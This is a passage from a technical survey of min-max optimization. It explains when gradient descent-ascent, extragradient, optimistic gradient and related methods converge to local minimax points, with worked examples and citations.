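No one can run GDA with an infinite ratio, and Jin and colleagues had also shown that every fixed ratio fails on some game. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) resolved the apparent conflict by proving that, at a stationary point where f_yy and S are both invertible, GDA is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold γ* if and only if the point is a strict local minimax point.

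The two results differ in whether γ or the game is fixed first. No single γ works for every game, but for any given game a large enough γ exists. For example, γ = 100 is too small for −x² + 0.2xy − 0.005y², which needs γ > 200. The earlier proof already implied that a finite threshold exists, since it covers "all sufficiently large γ", although Fiez and Ratliff describe the finite case as an open question. They add convergence rates and a way to compute the threshold. They also point out that control theorists had long known an equivalent of the infinite-ratio theorem from studying physical systems in which some quantities change much faster than others.

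When a point loses stability, a pair of complex eigenvalues of H, iω and −iω, reaches the imaginary axis. (A single eigenvalue cannot cross through zero, because f_yy and S are invertible.) These two eigenvalues sum to zero, so Fiez and Ratliff build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of pairs of eigenvalues of H. Its determinant is a polynomial in γ that vanishes wherever stability can change. They factor this polynomial and show that the relevant roots are the eigenvalues of a matrix with n₁n₂ rows, where n₁ and n₂ are the two players' parameter counts. The threshold γ* is the largest positive real eigenvalue of that matrix, or zero if there is none. In a scalar game the matrix is the single number a/b, which gives 3 for the game above.

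They tested the formula on a game with two variables per player, where it gives γ* = 2. In simulation, GDA circled the minimax point at a learning-rate ratio of 2 and converged to it at 2.5, 3, 5 and 10.

Fiez and Ratliff also prove that if GDA with equal step sizes is stable at a point that is not a strict local minimax point, it is unstable there at every step-size ratio above some finite γ₀. This γ₀ is only an upper estimate, and the point may become unstable at a much smaller ratio. They leave the exact threshold as an open problem.

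One of their experiments used a polynomial game with two strict local saddle points and a third stationary point, at the origin, that is not a solution in either order of play. From the same starting point, GDA converged to the origin with γ = 0.75, circled near the origin with γ = 2, and reached one of the saddle points with γ = 5 or 12.

In another of their games, the ratio determined which of two legitimate solutions a run reached. Starting from (−10, −2), a ratio of 1 led to a local saddle point at about (10.6, −9.0), while every larger ratio they tried led to a minimax point much closer to the start, at about (−11, −11). Runs from some other starting points reached no solution within 75,000 steps.

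These results are all local, and raising γ does not rule out cycles. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) proves that GDA with separate step sizes converges at a geometric rate, but again only for runs that begin near the solution.

### The two time-scale rule

GAN researchers had a theorem about unequal step sizes before any of this work. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. The paper's full title goes on to claim that GANs trained this way "Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium". The theorem, which they take from the mathematician Vivek Borkar's work of 1997, allows noisy gradients and needs the following assumptions:

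- The gradients change at a bounded rate, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation.
- Both learning rates shrink toward zero, slowly enough that their sums diverge but fast enough that the sums of their squares do not. The generator's rate must also become negligible relative to the discriminator's, so γ grows without bound.
- The noise in the gradients averages to zero and has bounded variance.
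- For each fixed generator, the discriminator's own training has a stable resting point, which varies smoothly enough with the generator. The generator's training, with the discriminator always at that resting point, has a stable resting point too.
- The parameters stay bounded.

The theorem depends mostly on its fourth assumption, which presupposes the kind of stable solution that training is then shown to converge to. Fiez and Ratliff object that this assumes stability without showing which points are stable. They add that convergence to a Nash equilibrium follows only if training already starts near one.

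The fourth assumption also describes a different kind of point from the local Nash equilibrium in the title. In the game −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, the maximizer settles at its best response to any fixed x, and the minimizer, facing that response, settles at x = 0. The assumption therefore holds, and with suitable learning rates the theorem gives convergence to the origin, which is not a local Nash equilibrium. Heusel and colleagues infer a Nash equilibrium because both resting points are stable, but the generator's stability was measured with the discriminator responding, not held fixed. For a zero-sum game, the theorem supports convergence to a point that solves the problem when the generator moves first.

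Their small demonstration, on the function (1 + x²)(100 − y²), does not test whether separate learning rates change which points attract. The origin is a strict local saddle point, which is stable at every ratio of learning rates if the steps are small enough. The curvature there is 200 in x and −2 in y, so a shared step size of 0.01 is too large for x, while 0.001 makes y very slow. With 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y, both players' errors shrink by about 2% per step near the origin. Separate rates help here because they match each player's step size to its own curvature.

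The GAN experiments match the theorem even less closely. Heusel and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each experiment, and for the DCGAN architecture they gave the generator the larger rate, 50 times the discriminator's on a dataset of celebrity faces. They argue that this does not contradict the theory, because the same learning rate can disturb the two players by very different amounts.

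Fiez and Ratliff's result for noisy gradients is closer to a method people can run. Both learning rates shrink on the same schedule, and their ratio stays fixed at a value above γ*.

### What a large ratio costs

The maximizer's step size α2 has an upper limit. In a scalar game at large γ, the fast eigenvalue is close to α2 b, and it must stay above −2 or y overshoots by more each time. Once α2 reaches that limit, the only way to raise γ further is to shrink α1. The error in the slow direction then shrinks by a fraction of about α1 S = α2 S/γ per step, so doubling γ roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The table above shows this between γ = 100 and γ = 1000. Taking more ascent steps instead of larger ones does not avoid the extra computation, because each step needs another gradient.

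The table also shows that the best ratio is larger than the smallest stable one. Near the threshold, the players still rotate around the solution and converge slowly, while far above it x barely moves. Fiez and Ratliff observed a similar pattern in small GANs, where a ratio of 4 mostly gave better images than 1, 2 or 8.

A training run does not provide the information needed to choose γ in advance, because the threshold depends on second derivatives at a point the run has not yet reached. Different solutions of the same game can also have different thresholds. Fiez and Ratliff's formula is impractical for neural networks because its matrix would have a trillion rows for two networks with a million parameters each.

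Worst-case bounds on the ratio are known for some classes of functions. If the second derivatives of f are at most L in size and f curves downward in y by at least m in every direction, the threshold a/b in a scalar game can be as large as κ = L/m. *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) shows that, with many variables, a ratio of order κ is enough for local convergence to every strict local minimax point in this class, and that no smaller order is enough. In practice κ is usually also unknown, and a ratio chosen for the worst case is larger than necessary on easier problems.

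Noisy gradients create a second drawback to letting the maximizing player learn faster. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) studies guarantees that do not require starting near a solution, for functions whose maximization in y is well behaved but not necessarily concave. The standard step-size ratio in this setting is of order κ². The paper proves that no guarantee covers the whole class at ratios of smaller order. It also proves that larger ratios only worsen the bound, because smaller descent steps slow x down and larger ascent steps amplify the noise in y, which then accumulates in x.

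### When the maximizer has no curvature

None of these thresholds exist when f_yy is singular, and the exception that Jin and colleagues leave open contains both good and bad points. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that f_yy is invertible when they match GDA's stable points to local minimax points.

Some solutions stay unstable at every ratio. According to *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, GDA is unstable at the saddle point of xy for every pair of positive constant step sizes. Fiez and Ratliff find the same failure in the Dirac-GAN, a toy GAN with one parameter per player, where a higher ratio only makes the players rotate faster. The non-strict minimax point of −x² + xy is also unstable at every ratio, because the condition a > γb becomes −2 > 0 for every γ.

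The opposite error is also possible. Consider

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + y⁴.

At the origin a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so μ² + μ + γ = 0, and both solutions have negative real parts for every γ. GDA therefore converges to the origin from nearby at every ratio if the steps are small enough (α1 < 2 and α2 < 1 is sufficient). But the origin is not a local minimax point, because at x = 0 the function is y⁴ and the maximizer gains by moving in either direction. It is a local maximin point, the solution of the reversed problem, and within those step limits no increase in γ makes it unstable. Fiez and Ratliff word their instability result as if it covered any point that is not a strict local minimax point, but their proof uses the invertibility of f_yy. The result fails in this game, where f_yy is 0 at the origin.

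## What do extragradient and optimistic gradient descent change?

In the game xy, GDA spirals outward at every fixed step-size ratio, so giving the maximizer larger steps doesn't help. Extragradient (EG) and optimistic gradient descent (OGD) counter the spiral by having each player use a gradient that accounts for the other player's anticipated next move. Korpelevich introduced EG for saddle point problems in 1976, and Popov introduced OGD in 1980. GAN researchers took up both methods again in the late 2010s.

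### The two updates

Write z for the pair (x, y) and v(z) for the step that GDA would take from z, namely −α1 f_x for the minimizer and α2 f_y for the maximizer. GDA is then z_new = z + v(z). EG first takes this step as a trial, computes the gradient at the trial point, and applies the result to the original point:

z_trial = z + v(z)

z_new = z + v(z_trial)/β

The original method has β = 1. Zhang and colleagues study the general form, in which the final step uses the trial step's step sizes divided by β.

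OGD in their general form is

z_(t+1) = z_t + k v(z_t) − v(z_(t−1)).

The original method has k = 2, which adds the change in v since the previous step to an ordinary GDA step. If the gradient has been turning, OGD steps as if it will keep turning the same way.

EG needs two gradients per step and OGD needs one, but they are close relatives. To halve the cost of EG, take the trial step with the gradient remembered from the previous trial point. Calling the trial points w_t, this gives

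w_t = z_t + v(w_(t−1))

z_(t+1) = z_t + v(w_t)/β

The next trial point is w_(t+1) = z_(t+1) + v(w_t) = z_t + (1 + 1/β) v(w_t). Since z_t = w_t − v(w_(t−1)), this becomes

w_(t+1) = w_t + (1 + 1/β) v(w_t) − v(w_(t−1)),

which is OGD with k = 1 + 1/β. So OGD is EG with a remembered gradient, and the points it visits are the trial points. The usual k = 2 corresponds to β = 1, and values of k just above 1 correspond to very long trial steps.

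### Which eigenvalues each method tolerates

Near a stationary point, v multiplies a displacement by the matrix H of scaled second derivatives. Take a displacement d along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ. The trial point lies at (1 + λ)d, and the step computed there is λ(1 + λ)d. Dividing that step by β and adding it to d gives

(1 + λ/β + λ²/β) d.

EG is therefore stable exactly when |1 + λ/β + λ²/β| < 1 for every eigenvalue λ of H. The corresponding condition for GDA is |1 + λ| < 1.

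With β = 1, EG differs from GDA only by the term λ². If λ is purely imaginary, say λ = iv, the players rotate around the point under GDA, and λ² = −v² is negative and pulls them inward. If λ is real and positive, λ² is also positive and pushes them further out. EG can therefore attract the players to a point that GDA rotates around, but it does not help where GDA moves straight away from a point. For example, on −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2 with equal step sizes α, GDA multiplies the displacement by 1 + α per step and EG multiplies it by 1 + α + α².

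In OGD, each new displacement depends on the previous two. A displacement that changes by a constant factor ρ per step must satisfy

ρ² − (1 + kλ)ρ + λ = 0,

and the method is stable when both roots have modulus below 1 for every λ. Zhang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to two inequalities:

|λ| < 1 and |λ|² (k − 3 + (k + 1)|λ|²) < 2 Re(λ) (k|λ|² − 1).

Each of these conditions defines a region of the complex plane. The GDA region is a disc of radius 1 centred at −1, which touches the imaginary axis only at zero. The region of the original EG contains the part of that disc within distance 1 of zero, the imaginary axis between −i and i except zero itself, and two thin bulges to the right of the axis. The bulges are widest near ±0.65i, where they extend 0.077 past the axis. The region of the original OGD has the same form but is smaller. It contains the part of the disc within about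 0.58 of zero, the imaginary axis up to ±0.58i, and bulges at most 0.067 wide.

Neither region contains the whole GDA disc. Along the negative real line, GDA is stable for eigenvalues down to −2, EG down to −1 and OGD down to −2/3, so both newer methods need shorter steps than GDA in strongly curved directions.

Close to zero, the conditions for the original EG and the original OGD both reduce to approximately Re(λ) < Im(λ)²/2. Writing λ = α1 μ as before turns this into

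Re(μ) < α1 Im(μ)²/2.

An eigenvalue that pushes outward therefore doesn't prevent convergence if the rotation is strong enough and the step is not too small. For example, GDA converges to the minimax point of the game −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2 only if the step-size ratio γ is greater than 3. At γ = 2.8, the eigenvalues are μ = 0.1 ± 1.67i, and EG converges to that point with α1 = 0.2 but moves away from it with α1 = 0.05. Some non-strict minimax points impose a similar lower limit on the step size.

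### Longer trial steps

Zhang and colleagues prove that raising β in EG, or lowering k in OGD, never makes a stable point unstable. They check the EG case by computer algebra, but a geometric argument also works. For a given λ, the factor 1 + (λ + λ²)/β lies on the line segment from 1 to 1 + λ + λ², and a larger β moves it closer to 1. The unit disc is convex and 1 is on its edge, so if a point on the segment is inside the disc, every point between it and 1 is too.

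As β grows without bound, the EG region approaches the set where Re(λ + λ²) < 0, whose boundary is a hyperbola. As k falls to 1, the OGD region approaches the unit disc centred at 0 minus the disc of radius 1/2 centred at 1/2. The gain slows training, because the final step shrinks relative to the trial step and each update makes less progress.

A final step that is too long removes the advantage over GDA. On the imaginary axis, EG is stable only for |λ|² < 2β − 1, so no imaginary eigenvalue is stable when the final step is at least twice as long as the trial step (β ≤ 1/2). Similarly, Zhang and colleagues show that OGD with k ≥ 3 is never geometrically stable on bilinear games such as xy.

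### Why extragradient converges on xy

In the game xy, the minimizer's gradient is y and the maximizer's is x. Starting from (1, 0) with both step sizes equal to 0.1, GDA leaves x at 1 and moves y to 0.1, which raises the squared distance from the origin from 1 to 1.01. EG treats (1, 0.1) as a trial point and uses the gradients there to take its final step from (1, 0). The minimizer's gradient at the trial point is 0.1 instead of 0, because the maximizer has moved, so x becomes 1 − 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.99. The maximizer's gradient is still 1, so y becomes 0.1, and the squared distance falls to 0.9901.

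For any starting point and any common step size α, EG gives

x_new = (1 − α²)x − αy

y_new = (1 − α²)y + αx

The terms ±α produce the same rotation as in GDA, and the factor 1 − α² shrinks both variables. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − α² + α⁴, which is below 1 whenever α < 1. At α = 0.1, a full turn takes about 62 steps and cuts the squared distance by about 46%. Convergence is fastest at α = 1/√2, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance.

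With α = 0.1, OGD converges almost as fast per step as EG but computes one gradient instead of two. The larger root of its characteristic equation has squared modulus 0.9899, so after the first few steps the squared distance also falls by about 1% per step.

### Convergence to local saddle points

The same mechanism covers all local saddle points whose Jacobian H is non-singular, meaning that it has no zero eigenvalue. H is non-singular exactly when the full Hessian of f is invertible. For equal step sizes α, Zhang and colleagues prove that

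- the original EG is stable at such a point if every eigenvalue of H has modulus below 1;
- OGD with 1 < k ≤ 2 is stable there if every eigenvalue of H has modulus below 1/k.

If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant L, any step size α < 1/L meets these conditions for EG, and any α < 1/(2L) meets them for the original OGD.

The proof starts from the fact that no eigenvalue of H has a positive real part at a local saddle point. Let r be the modulus of λ and let −s be its real part, so that 0 ≤ s ≤ r. For EG, expanding the squared modulus gives

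1 − |1 + λ + λ²|² = r²(1 − r²) + 2s(1 + r² − 2s).

If 0 < r < 1, the first term is positive. The second is nonnegative because s ≤ r makes the bracket at least (1 − r)². So the left side is positive, which is the stability condition.

The guarantees for EG and OGD thus cover the nonzero imaginary eigenvalues that GDA's guarantee excludes. They still don't ensure geometric convergence where H is singular, because a zero eigenvalue leaves the displacement along its eigenvector unchanged to first order in all three methods.

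Zhang and colleagues prove a result for EG and OGD analogous to the one for GDA. Both methods are stable at a strict local minimax point if γ exceeds some finite threshold and α2 is small enough. With small steps, they still need unequal step sizes to reach a strict local minimax point from which equal-step GDA moves directly away.

### The unwanted points remain

Enlarging GDA's stable region keeps every point that GDA converges to. Zhang and colleagues state that where GDA is stable, the original EG is also stable if all eigenvalues of H have modulus below 1, and the original OGD is also stable if they all have modulus below 1/√3. The OGD result extends Daskalakis and Panageas's proof, for equal step sizes, that GDA's stable points are also stable for OGD.

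In the maximin game (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2, extragradient multiplies the displacement by 1 − α + α² per step and converges for every step size α below 1. The earlier four-variable game has the same eigenvalues, so extragradient also converges to its stable point, which solves neither the minimax nor the maximin problem.

EG and OGD also gain unwanted points of their own. The origin of x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, the earlier example of a maximin point that attracts OGD but not GDA, also attracts EG whenever α < 0.258. Long trial steps can add worse points. Consider

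f(x, y) = −x² + 4xy + y².

At the origin, either player would gain by moving alone in any direction, so the point is neither local minimax nor local maximin. GDA never converges to it. With β = 20 and equal trial step sizes of 0.25, the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± i and the EG factor is 0.9875 ± 0.1i. Its modulus is about 0.993, which is below 1, so EG converges to the origin. The origin is a local robust point, which may be acceptable depending on the application, but it does not solve the min-max problem.

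### Both methods approximate the proximal point method

The two updates look like separate tricks, but both approximate a single older method. Martinet introduced the proximal point method in 1970, and Rockafellar developed it for saddle point problems in 1976. It uses the gradient at the point where the step will end:

z_new = z + v(z_new).

The new point appears on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation, which usually takes too much computation for large models. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) showed that EG and OGD approximate this step with less computation. EG estimates the gradient at the end point by computing it at a trial point. OGD estimates it by extending the latest change in the gradient one step further, as 2v(z_t) − v(z_(t−1)). For any smooth f, even if it is non-convex, the error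 in either method's approximation of the step shrinks faster than the square of the step size.

Along an eigenvector of H, the proximal point method multiplies the displacement by 1/(1 − λ). This equals 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … when |λ| < 1, and the other methods reproduce its first few terms. The following table compares the methods and shows how each behaves on xy when both players use step size α.

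| Method | Factor per step along an eigenvector | Change in squared distance on xy, α = 0.1 | Values of α that converge on xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1 + λ | × 1.0100 | none |
| EG, β = 1 | 1 + λ + λ² | × 0.9901 | α < 1 |
| OGD, k = 2 | 1 + λ + λ² − λ⁴ + … (larger root) | × 0.9899, after the first steps | α < 0.58 |
| Proximal point | 1/(1 − λ) | × 0.9901 | every α > 0 |

The proximal point method is stable when |1 − λ| > 1, so λ must lie outside a disc of radius 1 centred at 1. This region contains the entire left half of the complex plane, so at any step size the method converges to the points where small-step GDA is stable, whether or not they are solutions. The region also contains part of the right half, and near zero its boundary matches those of the EG and OGD regions. This resemblance is why all three methods can converge despite rotation and can also converge to unwanted points.

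Mokhtari and colleagues use the approximation to prove that EG and OGD converge from any starting point in bilinear games xᵀBy with an invertible matrix B, and in games whose objective curves strictly upward in x and strictly downward in y. In both classes, the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε is proportional to κ log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number. In a bilinear test with ten variables per player and a condition number of 100, the proximal point method converged fastest, and EG and OGD also converged at geometric rates.

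*Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) extended the argument to all smooth convex-concave functions with a saddle point. It proved that the function's value at the average of the first t points approaches the saddle value at a rate of 1/t. This was the first rate proved for OGD on such a general class of functions. Nemirovski had already analyzed EG as an approximate proximal method in 2004. In convex-concave games every stationary point is a global saddle point, so these theorems cannot show whether a method is more likely to converge to solutions than to other stationary points.

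OGD also resembles negative momentum, but no one has yet shown that the two are formally equivalent, according to *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026). The paper proves that alternating GDA with momentum −1/2 and step size 1/(5L) converges on every smooth convex-concave function with a saddle point, in the sense that the average squared gradient norm over T steps falls like 1/T. The players must take turns, because simultaneous updates with momentum fail on xy for every choice of parameters.

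### Convergence with negative step sizes

EG, OGD and momentum all alter the GDA update. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, kept the update and changed only the step sizes. In their schedule for bilinear games, the minimizer uses h and the maximizer −h in one step, and the signs swap in the next. A player with a negative step size moves in the direction that locally worsens its own objective.

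On xy, again starting from (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the first step leaves x at 1 and moves y the wrong way, to −0.1. In the second step, the minimizer's step size is −0.1, so x becomes 1 + 0.1 · (−0.1) = 0.99. The maximizer's is 0.1, so y becomes −0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0. The first step increases the distance from the origin, but the second reduces it by more. In general, each pair of steps multiplies both x and y by 1 − h², with no net rotation.

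This result narrows the common claim that GDA fails on xy whatever the step sizes. Shugart and Altschuler prove that GDA can converge on xy only if the step sizes vary over time, sometimes differ between the players and are sometimes negative. Negative step sizes are needed because one step multiplies areas in the (x, y) plane by 1 + α1 α2, where α1 and α2 are the players' step sizes. If neither is negative, this factor is at least 1, so a region of starting points can never shrink to the origin. Step sizes of opposite sign make the factor smaller than 1. The instability result of Hu and Simchi-Levi for positive constant step sizes still holds.

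Shugart and Altschuler's theorems cover four classes of unconstrained games, which are bilinear games, convex-concave quadratic games, smooth convex-concave games, and games with strict curvature for both players. In the bilinear and quadratic classes, a schedule that varies h over time matches the best possible rate for any method that uses only gradients. Other smooth convex-concave games need a different schedule. The Huber function, which equals x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − 1/2 beyond, has a constant gradient far from zero, so equal forward and backward steps cancel there and make no progress. They therefore let one randomly chosen player step backward and then forward, while the other steps forward once and rests. With h below 1/(3L), the average squared gradient norm falls like 1/T in expectation, which gives a guarantee for the best point visited but not for the last one.

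For games outside these classes, we have to consider the method's effect on x and y together. In a bilinear game, a pair of steps equals one step of ordinary gradient descent on half the squared norm of the gradient of f, so both players reduce the same quantity, which is zero at every stationary point, whatever its type. In any quadratic game, the pair multiplies the displacement by I − h²(∇²f)², where ∇²f is the full Hessian. Every stationary point with an invertible Hessian is therefore stable under the bilinear schedule if h is small. The game −x² + y² is an extreme case. The origin is a maximum in x and a minimum in y, the worst point for each player, and neither player can affect the other. The schedule still multiplies both variables by 1 − 4h² and converges to the origin.

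The randomized schedule is more selective about the points it converges to. On average, two of its steps combine an ordinary GDA step of size h/2 with a descent step of size h²/2 on half the squared gradient norm. For small h the GDA step dominates, so the average movement favors the same points as GDA with equal step sizes, but it also pulls toward points where GDA only rotates. Shugart and Altschuler note that local convergence in non-convex games, without a rate, follows for arbitrarily small steps from earlier results on consensus optimization, a GAN training method that combines the same two movements. They leave open whether guarantees of faster convergence extend to such games or to noisy gradients. Noise is a particular concern because the first-order movements cancel, so progress depends on a remainder of order h², which small gradient errors could outweigh.

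## Why can local minimax points be missed however small the steps are?

With a large enough step-size ratio γ and small enough steps, GDA, extragradient (EG) and optimistic gradient descent (OGD) all converge to strict local minimax points. That guarantee requires f to curve downward in every direction of y. If f is flat along some direction of y, small steps can themselves cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues prove this on the game

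f(x, y) = −x² + xy,

in which x minimizes with step size α1 and y maximizes with step size α2.

The origin is a local minimax point of this game, as the earlier examples showed, and it is also a global one. If y can take any value, the maximizer can make xy arbitrarily large whenever x ≠ 0, so x = 0 is the only choice with a finite worst case.

Not everyone accepts such a point as a solution. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, note that the origin stops being a global minimax point when y has a bounded range. If y must stay between −1 and 1, the worst case is |x| − x², which falls below zero once |x| exceeds 1. They suggest an alternative definition that lets the maximizer respond only along directions in which f curves in y. There are no such directions here, so the origin would not qualify. But the objection concerns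 distant moves by x. Within |x| ≤ 1 the origin still has the lowest worst case, which is all that a local definition requires.

### GDA diverges for all positive step sizes

The gradients are f_x = −2x + y and f_y = x, so one step of simultaneous GDA is

x_new = (1 + 2α1)x − α1 y

y_new = α2 x + y

Both eigenvalues of this update have modulus above 1 for all positive step sizes. If γ > 1, they form a complex pair with equal moduli, and their product, the determinant 1 + 2α1 + α1 α2, exceeds 1. If γ ≤ 1, both are real and greater than 1. The iterates therefore move away from the origin unless they start there.

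In alternating GDA, the maximizer uses the new x, so y_new = y + α2 x_new. This removes the α1 α2 term, which comes from the outward spiral, but the product of the eigenvalues is still 1 + 2α1. Since that is also above 1, the method fails to converge from almost every starting point. The minimizer's update multiplies areas in the (x, y) plane by 1 + 2α1, because −x² pushes x outward. The maximizer's update can't shrink them again, because f is linear in y and the update only shifts each point in the y direction by an amount that depends on x, which leaves areas unchanged.

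As on xy, varying the step sizes over time does not help as long as they stay positive, because each step still enlarges areas.

Zhang and colleagues prove that momentum does not fix this problem for simultaneous GDA either. Heavy-ball momentum adds m times the previous move to the current step. They show that the method is stable exactly when |m| < 1 and every eigenvalue λ of H lies inside an ellipse in the complex plane. The ellipse is centred at −(1 + m) and extends 1 + m in the real direction and 1 − m in the imaginary direction. A negative m makes it taller, but for every m it touches the imaginary axis only at zero and otherwise lies to the left of it. The eigenvalues of H for −x² + xy are α1(1 ± √(1 − γ)), whose real parts are positive for every choice of steps, so they always fall outside the ellipse. Nesterov's variant, which applies the momentum before computing the gradient, is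 also unstable whenever some eigenvalue has a real part of zero or more.

These proofs cover momentum with simultaneous updates and alternation without momentum, but not the two together, which can converge. If the players take turns with m = −1/2, α1 = 0.001 and α2 = 10, the largest eigenvalue has modulus about 0.9992. Convergence is slow and requires a very long step for the maximizer. EG and OGD also need a very long maximizer step.

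### How large the maximizer's step must be

If the players use equal steps, or if α1 is the larger one, the eigenvalues of H are real and positive, and both EG and OGD fail. EG multiplies the displacement by 1 + λ + λ², which is above 1 for positive λ, and a longer trial step (β > 1) does not change that. For OGD with a positive real λ, the second stability inequality reduces to

(1 − λ)² (2 + (k + 1)λ) < 0,

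which is never true.

If α2 > α1, the eigenvalues of H are a complex pair with real part α1 and squared modulus α1 α2. Substituting these into the EG factor gives

|1 + λ + λ²|² = 1 − α1 [(α2 − 2) − α1(α2² + 2α2 + 4)].

Standard EG (β = 1) therefore converges to the origin exactly when

α2 > 2 and (α2 − 2)/(α2² + 2α2 + 4) > α1.

The fraction is at most about 0.077, which it reaches at α2 ≈ 5.46, so α1 cannot exceed about 0.077 for any α2.

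At α2 = 3 the limit on α1 is 1/19, or about 0.053. Take α1 = 0.02 and start from (1, 0). The minimizer's gradient is −2 and the maximizer's is 1, so the trial point is (1.04, 3). The minimizer's gradient changes sign there, to −2.08 + 3 = 0.92, so the final step moves x inward to 0.9816. The maximizer's gradient at the trial point is 1.04, so y becomes 3.12. With α2 = 1, the trial point would be (1.04, 1) and the minimizer's gradient there would be −1.08, so x would move outward to 1.0216.

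In the run with α2 = 3, y swings out to almost 12 by the sixth step before the players spiral inward. After 1,000 steps, x is within about 0.002 of zero and y within about 0.024. With the same step sizes, simultaneous GDA increases the squared distance from the origin by about 10% per step in the long run, and alternating GDA by about 4%.

The next table gives the long-run factor by which one EG step multiplies the squared distance.

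| α1 | α2 | Factor per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.988 | converges |
| 0.0002 | 3 | 0.9998 | converges, about 60 times more slowly |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.09 | diverges, because α1 is too large |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.023 | diverges |
| 0.0002 | 1 | 1.0002 | diverges, but more slowly |

Standard OGD (k = 2) also needs α2 > 2, and at α2 = 3 it converges for α1 below 1/15. Making the trial step longer relative to the final step lowers the threshold on α2. If the trial step of EG has step size α2 and the final step is β times shorter, then for very small α1 EG needs α2 > 2β/(2β − 1), which is 2 for β = 1 and 4/3 for β = 2. OGD with k = 1 + 1/β has the same threshold.

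Zhang and colleagues analyze the limit in which the trial step is much longer than the final step. In this limit, EG needs α2 > 1 + 2α1, and OGD needs 1/α1 > α2 > 1. These are the widest ranges available, and both still require α2 to be greater than 1. Alternating OGD also needs α2 > 1. In all these cases the minimizer's step can be arbitrarily small, which Zhang and colleagues connect to the unequal roles of leader and follower in a sequential game.

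### The push and the correction shrink together

When α1 is small, one step of standard EG multiplies the squared distance by about

1 + 2α1 − α1 α2.

The term 2α1 is the outward push from −x². The term α1 α2 is the inward correction that EG derives from the rotation, and it equals the square of the rotation per step. Both terms are proportional to α1, so reducing α1 shrinks them by the same factor, and only α2 determines which is larger. If both step sizes shrink at a fixed ratio, the correction shrinks like α1² and the push like α1, so the push eventually exceeds the correction.

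Strict local minimax points do not have this problem because the maximizer's downward curvature contributes a pull of size α2|b|. This pull stays the same as α1 shrinks, so raising γ is enough to make it dominate.

The threshold of 2 is specific to this game. For f = ax²/2 + cxy with a < 0, the same calculation gives α2 > −a/c², so a stronger interaction between x and y lowers the threshold. For −x² + 4xy, the threshold is 1/8.

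Simply raising α2 may be impossible with more variables, because strongly curved directions of y limit it from above. Consider

f = −x² + x y₁ − y₂².

The origin is still a local minimax point, because the maximizer can respond through y₁ and has nothing to gain from y₂. The y₂ direction has the real eigenvalue λ = −2α2, and EG and OGD require its modulus to be below 1, so α2 < 1/2. But the first two variables require α2 > 1. No α2 satisfies both conditions, so EG and OGD fail for every pair of positive step sizes and every trial length. GDA also fails, because the first two variables form the earlier game.

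### Continuous-time models give the wrong answer

Researchers often simplify the analysis of a training method by letting all its steps shrink to zero at a fixed ratio. The updates then turn into an ordinary differential equation. For −x² + xy it is

dx/dt = 2x − y, dy/dt = γx.

Areas grow like e^(2t) under this flow whatever γ is, so the origin repels.

Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2023) that GDA, EG and OGD all have the same equation in this limit. The corrections that distinguish EG and OGD from GDA are of second order in the step size, so they vanish in the limit. On −x² + xy, the equation implies that all three methods diverge, although EG and OGD converge at α2 = 3 and α1 = 0.02. On xy, it implies that the players circle the origin forever, but GDA spirals outward and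 EG spirals inward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is unreliable for finding minimax points.

Higher-resolution equations keep the terms proportional to the step size. Chavdarova and colleagues used this technique from fluid dynamics to derive a different equation for each method. On bilinear games such as xy, the equation for GDA diverges and those for EG and OGD converge at a geometric rate, as the methods themselves do. They also prove that the OGD equation converges for all monotone problems, a class that includes every smooth convex-concave game. Their convergence results do not extend to games like −x² + xy, which is concave in x. However, they argue that the choice of equation matters for non-convex games too. The proof of a known negative result, that popular two-player methods are attracted to cycles containing no solutions, relies mainly on the cruder equation.

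A different refinement does settle the present example. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, model EG with an equation that, near a stationary point, changes the displacement along an eigenvector of H at the rate

λ/(1 − λ/2)

per step. This has a negative real part exactly when the real part of 1/λ is below 1/2. For −x² + xy with α2 > α1, the real part of 1/λ is α1/(α1 α2) = 1/α2, so the model gives α2 > 2. That is the exact threshold for standard EG. The model misses only the upper limit on α1, which arises because real steps are not infinitesimal.

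### Two-timescale extragradient

Chae and colleagues used this model to study EG at stationary points where f_yy is singular. Their method, two-timescale extragradient, is standard EG with α1 = η/γ and α2 = η.

They first needed a second-order condition that makes sense without an inverse of f_yy. Suppose the minimizer moves by u. This changes the maximizer's gradient by f_yx u. If the change has a component along a flat direction of y, the maximizer can move along that direction and gain more than enough to cancel a loss of order |u|², as in −x² + xy. So only the moves u that leave the flat directions of y untouched need testing. For these moves, the curvature in x after y responds is

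uᵀ (f_xx − f_xy (f_yy)⁺ f_yx) u,

where (f_yy)⁺, the pseudoinverse, inverts f_yy on its curved directions and is zero on its flat ones. Chae and colleagues call the matrix in brackets, restricted to these moves, the restricted Schur complement. Their refined condition is that f_yy has no upward curvature and the restricted Schur complement has no negative curvature.

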